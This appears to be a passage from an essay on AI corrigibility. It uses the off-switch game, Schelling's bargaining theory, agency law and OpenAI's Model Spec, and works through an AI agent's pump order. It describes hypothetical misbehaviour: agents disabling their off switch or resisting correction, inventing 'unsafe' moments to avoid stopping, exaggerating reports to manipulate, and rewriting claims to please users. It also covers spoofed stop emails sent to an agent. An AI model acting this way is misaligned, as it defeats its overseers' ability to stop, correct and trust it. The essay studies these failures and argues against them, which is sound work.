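In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a reason an agent would want to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure what U is.

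If π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the robot's expectation. A human who always decides well allows the action only when U isn't negative, so Δ is never below zero. Δ is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human then switches the robot off, it can infer that the action would have been a mistake.

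In an invented version of the pump case, shipping the Q pumps without asking is worth $1,000 to the user if the user still wants them and costs $3,000 if not. Asking is free, but the user may give the wrong answer:

| Agent's confidence that the user wants the pumps | Value of shipping now | Value of asking a user who is always right | Asking pays if the user errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
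| 80% | $200 | $800 | 43% |
| 95% | $800 | $950 | 14% |
| 99% | $960 | $990 | 3% |

The more confident the agent is, the better the user's judgement has to be before asking pays. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is the best choice exactly when:

(|μ| / σ²) · Pr(C) < E[π′(U)]

Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. Greater uncertainty makes the left side smaller, other things equal. The right side is zero if the human presses the switch at random, and the robot then has no reason to wait for the human's decision. An extreme case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. The car's goal of driving there safely is already certain and the toddler can't judge its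 driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants would be more willing to wait, but less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes this as a fine balance. The original game has a single round, and the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

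Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They describe an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to reach the goal, and the programmers' mistake was in the goal itself.

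Each side may also know things the other doesn't. The pump agent has read the datasheets, and the user may know that the plant is about to close. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to such cases. An agent that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer, even to a rational human. Giving the human more information, or the agent less, can reduce the agent's incentive to defer.

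These results are a reason not to let the agent decide case by case whether to obey a stop order. A calculation like the one in the table depends on the agent's confidence, and the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested became overconfident when they could see their own earlier answers. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 80% sure would ignore a user whose judgement is good enough to defer to. An agent that always stops when told to avoids that error, though some of the stops will turn out to be mistakes.

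### Why people want promises to bind

Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can gain by giving up their freedom to change their minds. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A promise also binds, but the person who receives it can release the speaker. People need promises whenever a deal leaves one side with an incentive to cheat. Schelling points out that the "right" to be sued gives corporations the power to make a promise. Few people would lend money to a firm they couldn't sue.

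The customer booked the crane because the agent's yes seemed to commit somebody. Corrigibility requires that the agent's own statements never oblige it to act against the user. If the yes committed the agent itself, then on Thursday it can't both keep that commitment and remain corrigible.

One answer would be to make the agent unstoppable. Schelling describes negotiators who gain strength from instructions that nobody can change in time, such as a buyer whose board has set a limit and can't meet again for months. A firm could give an AI agent instructions of this kind, and its customers would have good reason to trust the delivery date. But the same arrangement would have prevented the user from cancelling the order for P on Tuesday. The remaining answers keep the agent stoppable and are meant to protect the customer in another way.

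### Promises that mention the veto

The agent could have written, "Forty pumps will arrive on Monday unless my client stops the order." The user could have stopped the agent anyway, so by adding this condition the agent would only be telling the customer about a risk that already existed. If the user then stopped the order, the agent would not have broken a promise.

However, the customer gets less from this promise. Schelling notes that visible loopholes make a threat less credible, and the same seems true of promises. Suppose keeping the crane wastes $2,000 if the user stops the order, and giving it up costs the customer $500 in delay if the pumps arrive. The customer should keep the crane only if the chance of a stop is below 20%, but they can't tell from "unless my client stops the order" whether that chance is 1% or 40%.

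A better version would add, "If my client stops the order after noon on Wednesday, it will pay for your crane." The user can still stop the agent at any time, and the customer can book the crane without guessing how likely the user is to do so. The agent needs the user's approval to add that sentence, because it commits the firm's money. The payment wouldn't cover everything the customer might lose, such as income from a missed opening date.

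Schelling also suggests dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side risks much before seeing whether the other performs. The firm could deliver ten pumps at a time. That would suit a customer who can install them in stages, but not one who needs all forty lifted in by the same crane.

### The firm keeps the promise and the agent stops

The law has long dealt with people who make deals for others and can lose their authority at any time. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US legal rules, defines agency as acting on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions. The principal can revoke the agent's authority even after agreeing not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

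None of this cancels a deal that the agent has already made with authority. Glencoe's *Understanding Business and Personal Law*, a school textbook, explains that the contract is between the principal and the third party. So the agent can stop on Thursday, but the user's message doesn't release anyone from the promise, and the firm still owes the delivery or whatever the law requires for failing to make it. This fits the view of Wei and colleagues that only the person who received a promise, or someone with specific authorisation, can release the agent from it.

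*Apparent authority* protects customers who don't know that an agent has lost its power to act. The firm remains bound as long as something it has done leads the customer to reasonably believe that the agent still speaks for it. If the second agent wrote to the customer on Friday to confirm Monday's delivery, that message could bind the firm too, so someone should tell the customer about any change in who can speak for the firm. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent agency*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, this authority can never come solely from the agent's own acts. An AI agent couldn't create it just by claiming to represent a firm, but a firm that gives an agent a company email address has probably done enough to create it.

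The comparison has a legal limit. Kleinberger (2011) states in a law-school text that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense. If so, a court would need another reason to hold the firm responsible, such as treating the program's messages as the firm's own. The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada readily held the airline responsible for its chatbot.

This answer leaves the agent fully stoppable and lets the customer sue the firm. It works poorly if the firm has no money or the loss is too small to justify a claim. A cautious customer could ask the firm to deposit $2,000 with a bank before booking the crane. The deposit would bind the firm in the way Schelling describes, without making the agent harder to stop.

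### Stopping first and reporting afterwards

Even an obedient agent has to work out what "stop" means. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is told to stop halfway through putting up a building. Halting all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling what it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days.

For the pump order, stopping should normally mean taking no new steps. The agent shouldn't cancel the purchase, because the user may only want a pause. If a machine under the agent's control is holding a pump in the air, the agent should lower the pump before stopping. The operator should define such exceptions in advance, or an agent could call any inconvenient moment unsafe to avoid stopping.

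After stopping, the agent should report what it has left unfinished and who is relying on it:

> I have stopped. I have bought 40 units of Q and have not cancelled the order. A lorry will collect them at noon today unless somebody cancels it. Yesterday, with your approval, I promised the customer delivery on Monday, and they have booked a crane for $2,000. The customer does not know that I have stopped. Should I cancel the lorry, and may I tell the customer?

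The agent should stop before sending the report, because if it kept working until the user replied, it would be treating the instruction to stop as a proposal. The report may well change the user's mind, which is fine if the report is accurate. Exaggerating the customer's loss or repeating the appeal every hour would be manipulation, which the second of the four conditions prohibits.

An agent can't send a report after someone cuts its power, so it should update a handover note whenever it makes a promise or places an order, and keep the note where the harness can send it. The user may also fail to answer before noon, so the firm can approve a short notice in advance as an exception to the stop. The notice could read, "Work on your order has paused. Please call this number before Monday."

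### How OpenAI ranks instructions

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec settles the conflict in favour of the person giving the instruction. It ranks instructions by source. Fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the application's developer, instructions from the user, and guidelines that context can override. The model's earlier messages and the results of its tools have no authority. If two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

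Under these rules, Wednesday's "yes, Monday" doesn't oblige the agent to continue. If the user wrote "make sure they get the pumps on Monday" on Wednesday and "stop" on Thursday, the agent should follow the later message. If the customer emails "please don't stop", the email arrives through a tool, so the agent can pass it on but shouldn't obey it. Developers outrank users, so a developer's instruction to complete every confirmed order would, awkwardly, override the user's "stop". A developer who wants users to be able to stop the agent should state this explicitly.

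The document also requires the agent and user to share a clear *scope of autonomy*. This covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must ask the user. In one example, an agent booking a trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it starts. The agent may not go beyond the scope without approval, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Any sub-agents must work within the same scope and obey requests to stop, so the second agent would have to stop planning too.

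Every scope has a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. This limits what the agent can sensibly promise. If its scope expires on Friday evening, it can't count on being able to deal with a late lorry on Monday. Before promising the customer that it will, it should ask for a longer scope or name a person who will take over.

Before taking irreversible steps, the agent should prepare in case a crash or a stop request interrupts it. The suggested precautions include backups, trial runs, and a clear record of what it has done and how to reverse it. For the pump order, that record could be the handover note.

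OpenAI has since revised the document, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the rules around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when humans monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It also updates the chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

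Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and may teach a model something its developers didn't intend.

### An agent that anyone can stop

A serious objection is that if an agent's past statements never bind it, people may be able to talk it out of anything. Models already give up correct answers under pressure, and a competitor could exploit this by emailing the agent, "Your client has cancelled."

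The agent can let its principals stop it easily without letting everyone else do so. The competitor's email has no authority, but it might be a genuine message that the user has forwarded from another address. A short pause to check is usually cheap. Suppose an hour's pause costs $20 if the message is fake, and ignoring the message costs $500 if it is genuine. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the message is genuine is above about 4%. If the pause would last until Monday and waste the $2,000 crane, that chance would have to be above 80%. The agent should therefore pause briefly, contact the user through an address it already knows, and continue if the user confirms that the message was fake.

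Restarting requires more care than stopping, because a false "go ahead" can lead to irreversible actions. An agent that accepts a stop from the user's deputy might still require the user's own approval to resume.

The objection is stronger when the person with authority is unreliable. A user who stops the order on Thursday, restarts it on Friday and stops it again on Sunday will exhaust the customer's patience, and the agent can't prevent this without resisting correction. It can tell the user how each change affects the customer. It can also stop making firm promises on the user's behalf, since it has good evidence that the user may reverse them.

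### Orders can stop an action but can't change a fact

Suppose the user had replied to Tuesday's notice with, "I've decided. We're going with P, and I don't want to hear about the flange again." The user has the authority to buy P, with or without adapters, but that decision doesn't make P's 65 mm flange fit a pipe that needs a 50 mm one.

The agent should record the decision and the claim in separate entries: "The user has chosen P. P does not fit without an adapter." It needn't repeat the warning in every message, but it shouldn't change the claim because of the decision. If a fitter asks whether P fits, the agent should still say no. The user can change the agent's claim by providing evidence, such as a measurement showing that the pipe is 65 mm wide. The user can also tell the agent to assume for planning purposes that P fits, and the agent should then label the plan with that assumption.

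Accurate reports also make human control more useful. In the off-switch game, the agent benefits from deferring only when the human's decisions reflect the action's real value. A user who mistakenly believes that P fits will approve the wrong order, however good their judgement is. An agent that changed its reports to match the user's wishes would seem obedient but be harder for the user to correct.

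OpenAI draws this line less firmly in its October 2025 rules, which make honesty a default that explicit instructions can override. In one example, a developer tells a bot to hide which model it runs on, and the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction because it thinks any departure from the truth should be deliberate and visible, though only the person who gives the instruction can see it. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies.

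A stricter rule seems better for statements that others will rely on. If the user orders the agent to tell the customer that P fits, the agent should decline and tell the user that it has declined. None of the four conditions for corrigibility requires an agent to carry out every order, and the user can still stop the agent, replace it or write to the customer personally.
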